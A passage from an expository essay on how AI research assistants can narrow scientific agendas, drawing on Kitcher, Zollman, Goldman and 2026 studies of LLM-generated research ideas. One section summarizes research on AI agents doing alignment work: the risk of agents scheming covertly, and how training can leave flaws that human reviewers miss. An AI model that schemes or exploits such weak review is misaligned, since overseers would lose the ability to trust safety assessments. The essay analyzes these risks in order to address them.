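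Qiu and colleagues point out that personalizing assistants would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, since a single user and a single adviser can also lock in. Their formula suggests that the large chamber forms much more easily. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. With one user, the product of the two weights must exceed 1, so the user or the adviser must trust the other's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give a group's opinion less weight as the group grows, which would narrow this gap. Users in separate small chambers would also tend to settle on different errors, as flattered researchers do.

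The formula leaves out forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI capabilities that don't come from human data. In real-world data, Qiu and colleagues found sudden, lasting drops in the variety of concepts in people's messages to GPT models after new versions came out, but also some increases over time.

### Why a field should divide its effort

Concentration is a worry partly because the popular agenda isn't always the best one. The philosopher Philip Kitcher also argued, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), that researchers often shouldn't all take the best approach, even when they all correctly identify it.

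Kitcher imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. They all agree that crystallography is more likely to work, so they all choose it. But only model building works for this molecule, so they still haven't found its structure.

To find out when a community should split up, Kitcher supposes that a method with $n$ researchers succeeds with probability $p(1 - e^{-kn})$. Here $p$ is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and $k$ is how quickly it responds to extra people. The first few researchers add a lot and later ones add less. He also assumes that at most one of the two methods can work, so their chances add up. With $N$ researchers in total, the best number to put on the stronger method is

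$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

For example, with 100 researchers, $k = 0.05$, and chances of 50 percent for crystallography and 30 percent for model building, the best division puts 55 people on crystallography and 45 on model building. This gives the community a 74 percent chance of success, compared with 50 percent if all 100 choose crystallography.

An assistant could cause this loss without any bias. If each of the hundred chemists asked it which method was more likely to work, it could truthfully answer "crystallography" every time, and the community would lose a third of its chance of success. Kitcher accepts that a chemist can believe in one method while pursuing another, but argues that pursuing the weaker method only makes sense for someone who considers what the rest of the community is doing.

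Kitcher found that personal ambition can do much to spread researchers across methods. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. When all 100 chemists use crystallography, each has a 0.5 percent chance of winning. The first to switch to model building has a 1.5 percent chance, so people keep switching until neither method offers better odds. In this example they stop at a split of 66 to 34, and the community's chance of success is 73 percent, almost the best possible.

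That mechanism depends on researchers noticing when a method is crowded and acting on it. An assistant that conforms to consensus works against the mechanism because it recommends an agenda more strongly as the agenda becomes more crowded.

Ambition also fails when a method needs a critical mass of researchers. In another version of Kitcher's model, progress is slow until enough people join. If the chances stay the same but each method now needs 30 people to reach its full potential, a lone chemist who switches to model building has only a 0.1 percent chance of winning the prize, so nobody goes first. Six chemists who switch together have slightly better odds than they had before. Kitcher's suggested remedy is a lab director who can move a whole team. The independent funders in the entrenchment model might likewise achieve very little if they spread small grants across an agenda that needs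 a large group.

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is, but most researchers only get evidence about an approach if somebody is working on it. In 1954, for example, a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Few people then looked for the evidence that would have revived it. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren eventually did, and they won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

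*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) describes and replicates the philosopher Kevin Zollman's simulations of this problem from 2007 and 2010. A few clinicians choose between a familiar drug that works half the time and a new one that works 50.1 percent of the time. In each round, they prescribe whichever drug they think is better and share their results with the colleagues they are connected to. If everyone sees everyone's results, a run of bad luck with the new drug can convince the whole group that it is worse. They then stop prescribing it, so they get no new evidence that could change their minds. In Zollman's simulations, groups in which each clinician heard from only two others took longer to agree but more often settled on the better drug, because they disagreed long enough to test it properly.

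Rosenstock and colleagues found that this benefit of limited communication is fragile. With six clinicians and 1,000 trials per round, it shrank to about 2 percentage points when the better drug worked 51 percent of the time, and it was effectively gone at 53 percent. The benefit appeared only with few researchers, little data per round and a small difference between the options. Rosenstock and colleagues advise against limiting communication as a general policy, but they consider the value of temporary disagreement robust. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving group decisions work by prolonging such disagreement.

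An assistant that summarizes the whole field for everyone makes a community more like Zollman's fully connected group. How much this matters depends partly on the assistant's design. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a combined signal back to them. In this model, separate systems that learn from nearby or topic-specific data reliably improve what the population learns, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting people's beliefs reliably improves learning across different environments.

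### When more accurate advice makes everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) shows that the loss of variety from sharing an adviser can outweigh the benefit of better advice, even when that adviser is more accurate than anyone's alternative.

Kleinberg and Raghavan use hiring as their example. Two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, taking turns in random order. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a slightly more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second gets the algorithm's second choice. If they use separate evaluators who disagree about the best candidate, the second firm gets its own evaluator's first choice, who in many cases is better on average than a second choice. They prove that under fairly natural conditions, each firm does better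 with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

The calculated losses are small. In an example with three candidates, the shared algorithm lowers the total value of the hires by about 4 percent. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm has no effect, and if the algorithm is accurate enough, everyone should use it.

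Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms that each choose their advice selfishly will together get at least half of the best achievable value, however many firms and sources of advice there are. This limits the damage, but the loss could still be large.

The guarantee requires that for any two candidates, each source of advice is at least as likely to rank them correctly as to reverse them. Random error satisfies this condition, but conformity to consensus may not. If scalable oversight is the better agenda but the assistant usually ranks interpretability higher because more papers favor it, the condition fails for that pair. Robert Kleinberg and his co-authors found that the limit weakens as advice departs further from the condition, and that no limit holds if the departure can be arbitrarily large.

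Hiring is an imperfect comparison because a candidate can take only one job, so the second firm in the hiring model has to choose someone else. In research, a hundred people can all start the same project, which could make the loss from shared advice larger.

### When researchers do less of the work themselves

Assistants can also change a field's choice of problems without any shared lean. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology in science* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) models researchers whose assistants save time and never make mistakes. If assistants make it quicker to find out whether a project is promising, researchers become pickier and drop more projects. If assistants speed up the basic work of producing a paper, researchers publish weaker projects they would have dropped before. In both cases, time becomes more valuable, so researchers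 develop each published project less thoroughly. A field could therefore abandon more of its unusual projects even if its assistants had no preference for popular ones.

Saving effort can also reduce what a community knows. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) start from the idea that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. When people work something out for themselves, they learn about their own situation and add a little to shared general knowledge. For instance, a researcher might spend a month finding out which interpretability method suits her model and discover a flaw that also affects other people's models.

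An accurate assistant can tell Ruth which method to use, so she skips the month of work. Her decision may be better, but nobody hears about the flaw she would have found. As more people do this, general knowledge shrinks, which makes individual effort less useful, so people put in even less. In the model, general knowledge eventually disappears if the assistant is accurate enough and people cut back their effort readily enough. A more accurate assistant can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, and Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately making its advice less precise. Better ways of pooling what people discover always help in the model.

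*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how readily people cut back their effort, which determines whether knowledge collapses at all in this model. It also criticizes the model for assuming that AI can't produce general knowledge. This objection is important for research, where assistants can run experiments and might find the flaw themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate it with a version in which AI generates some new knowledge without human effort. Knowledge can still collapse in that version, but to a low level instead of zero.

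People may also notice that something has gone wrong and start working things out for themselves again. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes research on Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying can leave a population no better off on average, because people who copy don't collect new information. The paradox disappears if people can override the AI and relearn for themselves after a copied answer fails, which requires them to notice the failure.

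### Correlated evidence in alignment research

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research and help judge whether the next generation of agents is safe. The result is an estimate of how likely the new agents are to be scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The paper assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves. It argues that their honest mistakes could still produce a convincing but false assurance of safety, and that alignment researchers may not see the failure until it is too late.

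In one example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory might be wrong.

Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the odds that the successor is scheming start out even, and each paper, taken at face value, halves them. Ten independent papers bring the probability down to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is still a 20 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers show nothing and the odds remain even. The probability of scheming is then about 10 percent, a hundred times higher. Another ninety papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

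Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlations. AI agents share weights, training data and training methods. Human reviewers share biases. Studies share assumptions and techniques, whoever carries them out. Bowkis and colleagues also describe choosing research directions as a task that is hard to supervise, which connects their argument to Ruth and Daniel's decision. If assistants steer most of the field into interpretability, more of the evidence about any new model will depend on interpretability's assumptions, even if people write every paper.

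Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes because later work corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous ether, the medium through which most nineteenth-century physicists thought light traveled. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The delay did little harm. But in alignment, an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone discovers the error, and the consequences could be catastrophic.

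Human researchers share biases too, since they read the same papers, train in the same groups and follow the same fashions. Bowkis and colleagues grant this, and the ether is an example. Correlated errors therefore count against AI-run research only if they are more correlated than those in the human research it replaces. If ten human papers have errors with a correlation of 0.2, they are worth 3.6 independent papers. If ten AI papers have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 1.8. But if both correlations are 0.5, replacing people with AI loses nothing in this respect. Bowkis and colleagues say only that shared weights, data and training may make AI research more correlated. This is plausible, since two copies of one model have more in common than two people do, but they don't measure the effect.

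The lack of safe feedback also affects research run by humans. A human team that wrongly declared a system safe would put the world in the same position, so the lack of feedback makes shared mistakes more dangerous whoever makes them. Researchers do get some safe feedback, because they can test alignment methods on today's weaker models, whose misbehavior is often easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that methods that pass those tests will still work on systems more capable than people.

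Their argument about training is harder to answer by pointing out that humans are biased too. Developers train AI agents to produce work that people approve of. This training tends to remove the types of mistakes that reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss, which makes human review a weaker check than it appears. Human researchers also learn what reviewers like, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the pressure on AI agents to be stronger.

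They also expect AI agents to make some mistakes that no person would make, which they consider a danger because reviewers may not recognize them. But if people and AI agents make different mistakes, their errors are less correlated, so a mixture of human and AI evidence could be worth more than the same amount from either alone. Much of that benefit would disappear if the human researchers took their projects and methods from the same assistants instead of choosing them independently.

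Researchers could measure some of this. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so the agents haven't seen the answers. If several human teams and several AI agents attempted the same problems separately, researchers could use the pattern of their mistakes to estimate $\rho$ within each group and between the two groups.

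## When following the consensus is the right answer

Suppose nine experts judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 70 percent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. If eight say yes and one says no, and nothing else favors either answer, the dissenter has about a 0.3 percent chance of being right. *Testimonial Norms* reports that some philosophers conclude that non-specialists with no other information should "go by the numbers" and adopt the majority's opinion.

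An assistant has good reason to side with the majority, because it answers questions in thousands of fields, mostly for people who can't check the answers. Someone who doubts vaccines or evolution can often produce an argument that a newcomer can't refute on the spot, and an assistant that gave such arguments as much weight as the consensus would mislead far more people than it helped.

The philosopher Peter Vickers takes the argument furthest in *What is future-proof science?* (2022). He argues that the best way to identify lasting scientific claims is to ignore the direct evidence and look only at who agrees. A claim qualifies if the relevant community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95 percent of it would call the claim a scientific fact. According to Vickers, no claim that met these criteria has been overturned.

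That record is hard to check because nobody polled nineteenth-century physicists about the ether. Polling scientists is easier now, and a team led by Vickers got replies from 6,807 of them, a response rate of 33.9 percent (Durham University, 2024).

Ruth and Daniel's question falls far short of this standard. Far fewer than 95 percent of alignment researchers agree on the best agenda, and few would call it a scientific fact that one agenda is best. A smaller majority can still be good evidence, but how good depends on whether its members judged independently, as the nine experts did.

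### When another believer adds nothing

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a novice, who can't rely on their own opinion of the subject, should choose between experts who disagree. One option is to count how many other experts are on each side. Goldman objects that a guru with a thousand devoted followers would then outweigh ten people who had each examined the evidence.

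His argument uses Bayesian probability. Let $H$ be a hypothesis, $X$ the fact that one expert believes it, and $Y$ the fact that a second expert does too. The two beliefs together multiply the odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

The first fraction measures the evidence from the first expert's belief alone, and the second measures what the second expert's belief adds. If the second expert blindly follows the first, they will agree whether $H$ is true or false, so both probabilities in the second fraction are 1 and the second expert's belief adds no evidence.

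Experts who follow other experts don't have to do so blindly. Suppose a novice starts out 50 percent confident in $H$, and the first expert believes $H$ 80 percent of the time if it is true and 40 percent if it is false. Learning that the first expert believes $H$ doubles the odds, so the novice should move to 67 percent. If the second expert goes along with the first 90 percent of the time whether or not $H$ is true, that agreement adds no evidence, and the novice should stay at 67 percent. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. But if the second expert checks the reasoning, and agrees 90 percent of the time when $H$ is true and 45 percent when it is false, the odds double again and the novice should reach 80 percent.

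Goldman describes two ways the second expert's agreement can add evidence. The second expert can reach the belief separately, for instance by running their own experiment, or can check the first expert's reasons and agree only after finding no flaws. They don't have to be completely independent, but they must be more likely to agree when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

A small group's choice can be better evidence than a larger group's if more of its members compared the options. Suppose that of 90 alignment researchers, 60 work on interpretability and 30 on scalable oversight. Fifty of the interpretability researchers took up the agenda because a funder offered grants for it, their lab already had the software, or their training program taught it, and they would have done so whether or not it was the better agenda. The other ten compared the two and chose interpretability.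 If 20 of the scalable oversight researchers also made that comparison, the informed choices favor scalable oversight two to one.

These numbers are invented. The funder may have had good reasons, and if so, its judgment should count once, however many grants it made. The fifty papers are still evidence for what they found, since a researcher who chose a topic for the money can do sound experiments on it.

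Funding may affect findings too. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The difference might also arise because companies picked better drugs to study. He considers a bias shared by a whole field more serious, because a novice who asks for a second opinion will get the same bias again.

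People give different reasons for interpretability's popularity. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A rocket interpretability analogy* credits its well-scoped projects and quick feedback, which most other potentially helpful alignment directions lack. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a critical post from 2024, makes the broader claim that the field as a whole mostly works where progress is easy to see, like someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight. The post largely assumes this without defending it, and concedes that many researchers would disagree. If the commenter is right, interpretability's popularity is decent evidence that people can make progress on it, but weak evidence that the progress will make AI systems safe.

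*When experts disagree* (2006) objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent believers is not generally true and that his formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. One apparent exception is a follower who chose the leader well. If fifty researchers each compared several funders and picked the same one, their choices are some evidence about that funder's judgment. The philosopher Zach Barnett instead asks whether an observer should have expected the agreement in advance. If two or twenty people were certain to agree, their shared belief counts as only one opinion. Daniel could apply a version of this test to the literature. If he can predict a paper's agenda from its author's funder and training, he learns very little from the choice of agenda.

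Likewise, if the assistant recommends interpretability only because most papers do, it is a non-discriminating reflector of the literature, and Daniel should not count its advice as an additional opinion. The assistant can add something if it examines the arguments, as one of Goldman's critical experts would.

### Believing a hypothesis and working on it

Even a well-founded majority opinion doesn't settle what to do next. In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, or treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, or working on it. Many nineteenth-century chemists used John Dalton's atomic theory in their research but didn't accept it, as Whitt describes in *Theory Pursuit*.

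According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, Laudan held that scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is solving them fastest. An assistant that learns from decades of papers may be better placed to apply the first rule than the second, because a fast-growing agenda may still have solved few problems overall. But both rules depend on how people count problems, since an interpretability researcher who explains a thousand internal features of a model might claim to have solved a thousand problems or only one.

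Marshall and Warren's work on stomach ulcers shows that a theory can be worth pursuing before the evidence justifies accepting it. In *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, Fleisher (2022) argues that when they began, the evidence favored the theory that excess acid caused ulcers over their theory that bacteria did. Fleisher supposes that a rational observer might have given the bacterial theory a 15 percent chance, yet almost nobody was working on it. That neglect was a reason to doubt the theory, since other researchers had presumably judged it unpromising, but also a reason to test it, because even a negative result would have told the field something new.

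Not every rejected idea is worth pursuing. Marshall and Warren had seen bacteria in stomach samples, and they knew that the influential study that found none had not used a silver stain, so they had a specific reason to doubt the evidence against their theory. Fleisher points out that flat-earthers have no such reason.

An assistant can handle a doubtful alignment hypothesis the same way. Suppose Daniel suspects that reviewers will catch more flaws in AI-written programs if a second AI system argues against the first, but most experts doubt it. The assistant agrees with the experts and gives Daniel's hypothesis a 15 percent chance of being right. A decisive test would take two weeks, and a positive result would save other researchers 50 weeks of work. The expected saving is 7.5 weeks, which is more than the test would take, so the assistant can tell Daniel that he is probably wrong and that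 he should run the test.

With these costs, the test is worthwhile if the hypothesis has more than a 4 percent chance of being true. A negative result might add to the benefit by saving others from trying the same thing. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) also treats the decision to pursue an idea as a comparison of expected gains and costs. Its example is the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists expected to learn a great deal whether or not they found the Higgs boson.

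### What popularity says about the next project

If ten competent groups independently test a hypothesis and all confirm it, the tenth result makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, but an eleventh group has less left to discover. A claim's popularity can therefore be good evidence for it without being a good reason to work on it.

With the same numbers as in the earlier example, suppose 80 of Kitcher's chemists already use crystallography, the more promising method, and 20 build models. One more crystallographer raises the community's chance of success by about 0.04 percentage points, while one more model builder raises it by about 0.54, so a newcomer is about 12 times as useful on the less promising method.

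Even a direct survey of priorities can leave out how crowded an area is. For *Expert Survey*, researchers asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of AI safety and security research, then multiplied the two ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents scored 19.70. Daniel needs to know how many people work in that area, but unless the experts considered crowding when they judged tractability, the score would be the same with five people as with five hundred.

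### Nine explanations of superconductivity

An assistant that respects these distinctions has to describe disagreement accurately, and high-temperature superconductivity is a hard test of whether models can. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance. In the standard theory, vibrations of the crystal help electrons pair up, but this can't explain why some materials, including the copper-based cuprates, superconduct at such high temperatures. Physicists have argued for decades about the explanation.

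In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to measure support for rival mechanisms of superconductivity. They took 179,538 publications on the subject from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, nearly 18,000 papers. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and physicists refined the groups into nine mechanisms. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 to 5, guided by about 25 expert-labeled examples. It gave 5,446 papers a score above zero for at least one mechanism, and these papers gave some support to 1.8 mechanisms on average.

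Three mechanisms had the most support in the results: antiferromagnetic fluctuations, crystal vibrations, and strong interactions among electrons. An explanation that was common for one family of materials could be rare for another. Crystal vibrations dominated the early literature, but support spread across several competing explanations after the discovery of cuprate superconductors in the 1980s.

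Cheng and colleagues tested the scoring on 50 randomly chosen papers by rewording the prompts and abstracts, varying the temperature setting and switching models. The overall pattern held, and switching models caused the most disagreement. This is a limited check. Only about 30 percent of the full set had any score above zero, so a random 50 would include about 15 such papers. The models all came from OpenAI, and an error they shared would not show up as disagreement.

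The map also may not show what physicists believe. Cheng and colleagues point out that many of its patterns match established understanding in the field, but they did not compare it with a poll. They kept only highly cited papers, which could have removed unpopular views at the start. In one analysis, they also weighted papers by citations and by how recent their techniques were. This made popularity part of the measurement, and it increased support for an explanation of cuprates based on waves of electric charge. They acknowledge that their method doesn't fully separate findings from authors' interpretations, and that it can't distinguish supportive citations from critical ones or determine which mechanism is correct.

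The study does show that a model can describe a divided field in detail when the task requires it to score every rival view. When asked an ordinary question, the assistant has to decide which views to mention. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) tested that situation in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, using 67 questions about cuprates. Experts graded the answers without knowing which of six systems had written them.

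Google's NotebookLM gave more balanced answers than four systems that searched the web. It was given a collection of 1,726 experimental papers and told to summarize the major points of view, either of which could explain the advantage. It sometimes overemphasized competing viewpoints. The experts also found that the systems confused speculation with accepted consensus and struggled to tell central theories from peripheral ones. Some answers cited early evidence about how electrons pair in one type of cuprate without mentioning later work that had revised it, even when that work was in the collection. The answers date from December 2024, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is out of date.

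A newer experiment suggests that the form of the evidence still matters. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tested models on sets of logical constraints that could not all be true. One answer satisfied the most constraints, while another satisfied fewer but better fitted expected biology. When the constraints were explicit, Claude Opus 5 found the best-supported answer in 96 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 90 percent. When the same constraints appeared as reports from different laboratories, Claude often chose the biologically expected answer. GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected by the change. A biologist might reasonably distrust a few surprising reports, but an assistant that does so should say that it is relying on prior expectations.

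### A calibrated answer for Daniel

If Daniel asks whether to work on interpretability, a well-calibrated answer would start with how opinion divides and how the assistant knows, including whether it is counting papers or researchers' opinions. In a survey by AE Studio, alignment researchers accurately predicted their colleagues' views on the relative promise of different directions, yet they didn't think the field was on track to solve alignment. A count of their papers would not have revealed that doubt. If no good poll exists, the assistant should say so.

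The answer would then explain how strong the agreement is as evidence. It might report that many interpretability papers come from a few labs and training programs, and that nobody knows how many of their authors seriously considered an alternative. It would give the best evidence for and against each agenda, including recent results that weren't available when older papers were written, and say what would change the assessment.

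The assistant should separate its estimate of how likely interpretability is to produce useful results from its advice about what Daniel should do. The advice also depends on how many people already work on each agenda, what Daniel is good at and what a first experiment would require. The assistant could give Ruth and Daniel the same estimate and recommend different projects without flattering either of them.

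Researchers can also test whether an assistant is calibrated. About 15 percent of the hypotheses to which it gives a 15 percent chance should turn out to be true. Whole agendas may take decades to succeed or fail, so the assistant should also give percentages for smaller predictions, such as whether a particular interpretability method will find a planted flaw in a model within six months. Daniel could then check how accurate its past estimates were before he relied on the next one.

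## Experiments on the research ideas that assistants propose

Daniel could give an assistant a few papers and ask for a project that builds on them, instead of asking it to choose between two agendas. Several research groups ran large experiments like this in 2026 and compared the assistants' ideas with work that people had published.

### One new idea from five papers

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) started with 37,802 ideas in AI and machine learning, and its latest version has 219,655 ideas from 12 fields. Tang and Yang grouped papers that cite the same earlier work into 155 research areas, on topics from lithium-ion batteries to forest governance. Within each area, they drew sets of five related papers. For each set, they gave an assistant the titles and abstracts and asked for one new idea.

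The study used five agent frameworks. The simplest sends a model a single prompt. AI Scientist can search the literature and revises its idea over five rounds. ResearchAgent develops a problem, a method and an experiment in turn, scoring its drafts as it goes. Agent Laboratory simulates a conversation between a "postdoc" and a "PhD student", and Co-Scientist ranks competing hypotheses and improves the best ones. All five ran on four fairly small open models, and on GPT-5.4 for a small sample of the paper sets.

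One set of papers covered neural networks that learn from graphs, which are collections of linked points. One of these papers used random walks through the graph, and another used a polynomial form of attention. When the frameworks ran on Google's Gemma 4, every one produced a proposal based on random walks, polynomials or both, with names such as PolyWalker, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN and AdaptiveWalk-GNN.

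To compare ideas with papers, Tang and Yang had a model extract the research question and method from each, so that length and format would matter less. A second model turned each extract into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. If each embedding $e$ has length 1, the distance between two texts is

$$1 - e_1 \cdot e_2$$

which is 0 when the two embeddings are identical. Breadth is the average distance between two ideas in the same research area. Distance from the seed papers is how far an idea lies from the average of the five papers behind it. For the third measure, coverage, Tang and Yang listed the most frequent tenth of a field's keywords in the following year and counted how many of them appeared anywhere in a group's ideas. The human comparison for breadth was other papers from the same area. For distance and coverage it was follow-on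 papers, which cite at least one of the five seed papers.

| Measure | Assistants' ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the seed papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Coverage of next year's frequent keywords | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The difference in breadth was small, about 8 percent, and there was none in mathematics. The design itself causes some narrowing, because different frameworks and models worked from the same sets of five papers. Each area had 20 sets per year, and each set went to 20 combinations of framework and open model, so about 5 percent of the pairs of ideas shared a starting point. This can't explain the whole gap, because breadth would fall only to 0.570 even if all those pairs were identical and the rest were as varied as human papers. The prompts may also have contributed. Agent Laboratory's prompt includes a question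 about which machine-learning models to use, whatever the field.

The distance gap is larger, about a fifth, but harder to interpret. A human paper counts as a follow-on if it cites just one of the five seed papers, perhaps for a dataset or a background fact, so it may be about something else. The assistants, however, had instructions to build on the papers they were given, and in ResearchAgent's prompt one of the five is presented as the study that the new research should enhance. An assistant that follows these instructions will stay close to its sources. Access to a literature search moved the ideas somewhat further from the seed papers, since the largest gap was for the single-prompt framework, the only one that couldn't search.

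Tang and Yang also had a model judge what was new in each idea. Only 10.5 percent of the ideas asked a research question that was absent from the five papers, while 90.4 percent introduced a new method. The assistants almost always kept the existing question in the natural sciences and engineering, and asked new questions more often in sociology and business. There is no matching figure for the human follow-on papers, and many of those probably apply a new method to an old question too.

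A method also counts as new if it is missing from five papers, however common it is elsewhere. An assistant that applied the year's most fashionable technique to every problem would score very well on new methods. The 90.4 percent is therefore compatible with both strong conformity to the consensus and no conformity at all.

### Why narrow ideas can miss the next fashion

The assistants' ideas covered fewer of the next year's frequent keywords than the human papers did. This seems odd at first, because assistants that favor popular work might be expected to anticipate what a field will write about next.

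Part of the explanation is that coverage increases with variety. Suppose a field will have 100 frequent keywords next year. If an assistant gives a group of 100 researchers projects on the most popular keyword, the group covers 1 percent of the list. A second group that splits its projects between fashionable and obscure topics might cover 40 percent. The first group follows fashion much more closely but scores far worse. A better measure of preference for popular topics would be the share of ideas that use any frequent keyword, which would be 100 percent for the first group and about half for the second.

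The human authors also had an advantage in timing, because they could read work published after the seed papers and were writing while the new keywords were spreading. The assistants' search tool returned only earlier papers. Tang and Yang point out that the models' training data may have included later papers, which would have helped the models and made the measured gap too small. Still, an assistant can be both conformist and out of date. If researchers had recently begun moving to scalable oversight, for example, it might keep suggesting extensions of last year's interpretability papers.

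A fourth measure comes closer to popularity. New ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang estimated each idea's likely impact from the citations of the 20 most similar earlier papers in its area. They compared each paper's citations with those of other papers from the same area and year, on a logarithmic scale where zero is average. The ideas from each of the five frameworks scored between 0.41 and 0.43, so they resembled papers with about one and a half times the typical number of citations.

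A lean towards popular work would produce this result, but the seed papers may have been highly cited to begin with, and ideas that stay close to them would score similarly. The comparison with human follow-on papers can't separate these explanations, because their score of 0.49 was based on their own citations, which measure how much attention they received rather than whether their authors were drawn to popular topics. The score is also not strong evidence that people's ideas were better, because the citations of similar papers predict a paper's own citations only weakly (a correlation of about 0.16).

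### Hypotheses for the same puzzle

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (the title changed between versions), gave assistants a question instead of a set of papers. They collected 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and had a model summarize each one's background and central puzzle without revealing its hypotheses. They used a similarity check to remove summaries that still revealed a hypothesis. Then 26 models proposed their own hypotheses.

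Their example is about lenders that make small loans to groups and hold every member responsible if one defaults. The puzzle is why people repay these loans more reliably than individual ones. The human hypothesis is that group members watch and pressure one another.

Nineteen of the models were chat models that answered without extended reasoning. Their hypotheses for the same puzzle were more alike than any other group's. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their hypotheses differed more from one another, from the chat models' hypotheses and from the authors'. The other two were agents that search the web. Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company had more similar ideas than models from different companies.

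Each puzzle came from one team of authors, so the study can't show how similar 19 human teams' hypotheses about the same puzzle would have been. Bao and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about whether reasoning models' hypotheses range more or less widely than people's. Their estimates of range also depend on reducing the embeddings to two or three dimensions, which can distort distances. Direct comparisons between pairs of hypotheses avoid this problem and are better evidence that chat models converge.

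The other main result concerns null hypotheses, which state that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. The human authors rarely proposed them, and every model, including the agents that could search the web, proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because researchers often don't publish null results, so models see few of them in training.

If that is the cause, it is a form of amplification. Suppose 5 percent of human hypotheses are null. In the simple model with $\gamma = 2$, only about 0.3 percent of the assistant's hypotheses would be null. The majority here is a type of claim rather than a research agenda, but the two can be connected. Daniel's doubt about interpretability amounts to a null hypothesis, for example that a particular tool doesn't help reviewers find flaws. An assistant that rarely proposes null hypotheses would rarely suggest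 that he test it.

However, the experiment may have discouraged null hypotheses. The prompt specified "publishable" hypotheses, and a model that has learned how rarely journals publish null results could reasonably leave them out. Many puzzles were also worded as if there was an effect to explain. For example, it would be odd to answer the question of why group loans have higher repayment rates by proposing that they don't. Similarly, the instructions for summarizing papers included "how androgen levels influence stomach disease" as an example of a good puzzle, which presupposes an influence. The human authors chose their own questions and already knew the results when they wrote their papers. Repeating the experiment with neutral instructions, and with questions about whether an effect exists, would show how much of the difference remains.

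### A preference for combining

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the "research taste" of people and models, meaning the kinds of gap a researcher notices and the kinds of contribution they make. They started with 11,683 papers, about half from leading machine-learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they used a model to identify the earlier studies that had most directly shaped it, usually about six. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those studies, and each proposed one idea.

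GPT-5.4-mini sorted all the human and AI ideas by seven reasons for doing a study and seven types of contribution. The reasons include a missing explanation and unrealistic assumptions in earlier work. Another is the need to connect separate lines of research, which Chen and colleagues call a bridge opportunity. The contributions include proofs, new measurements, tools, and combinations of existing approaches, which they call synthesis.

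| Type of idea | Human papers | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
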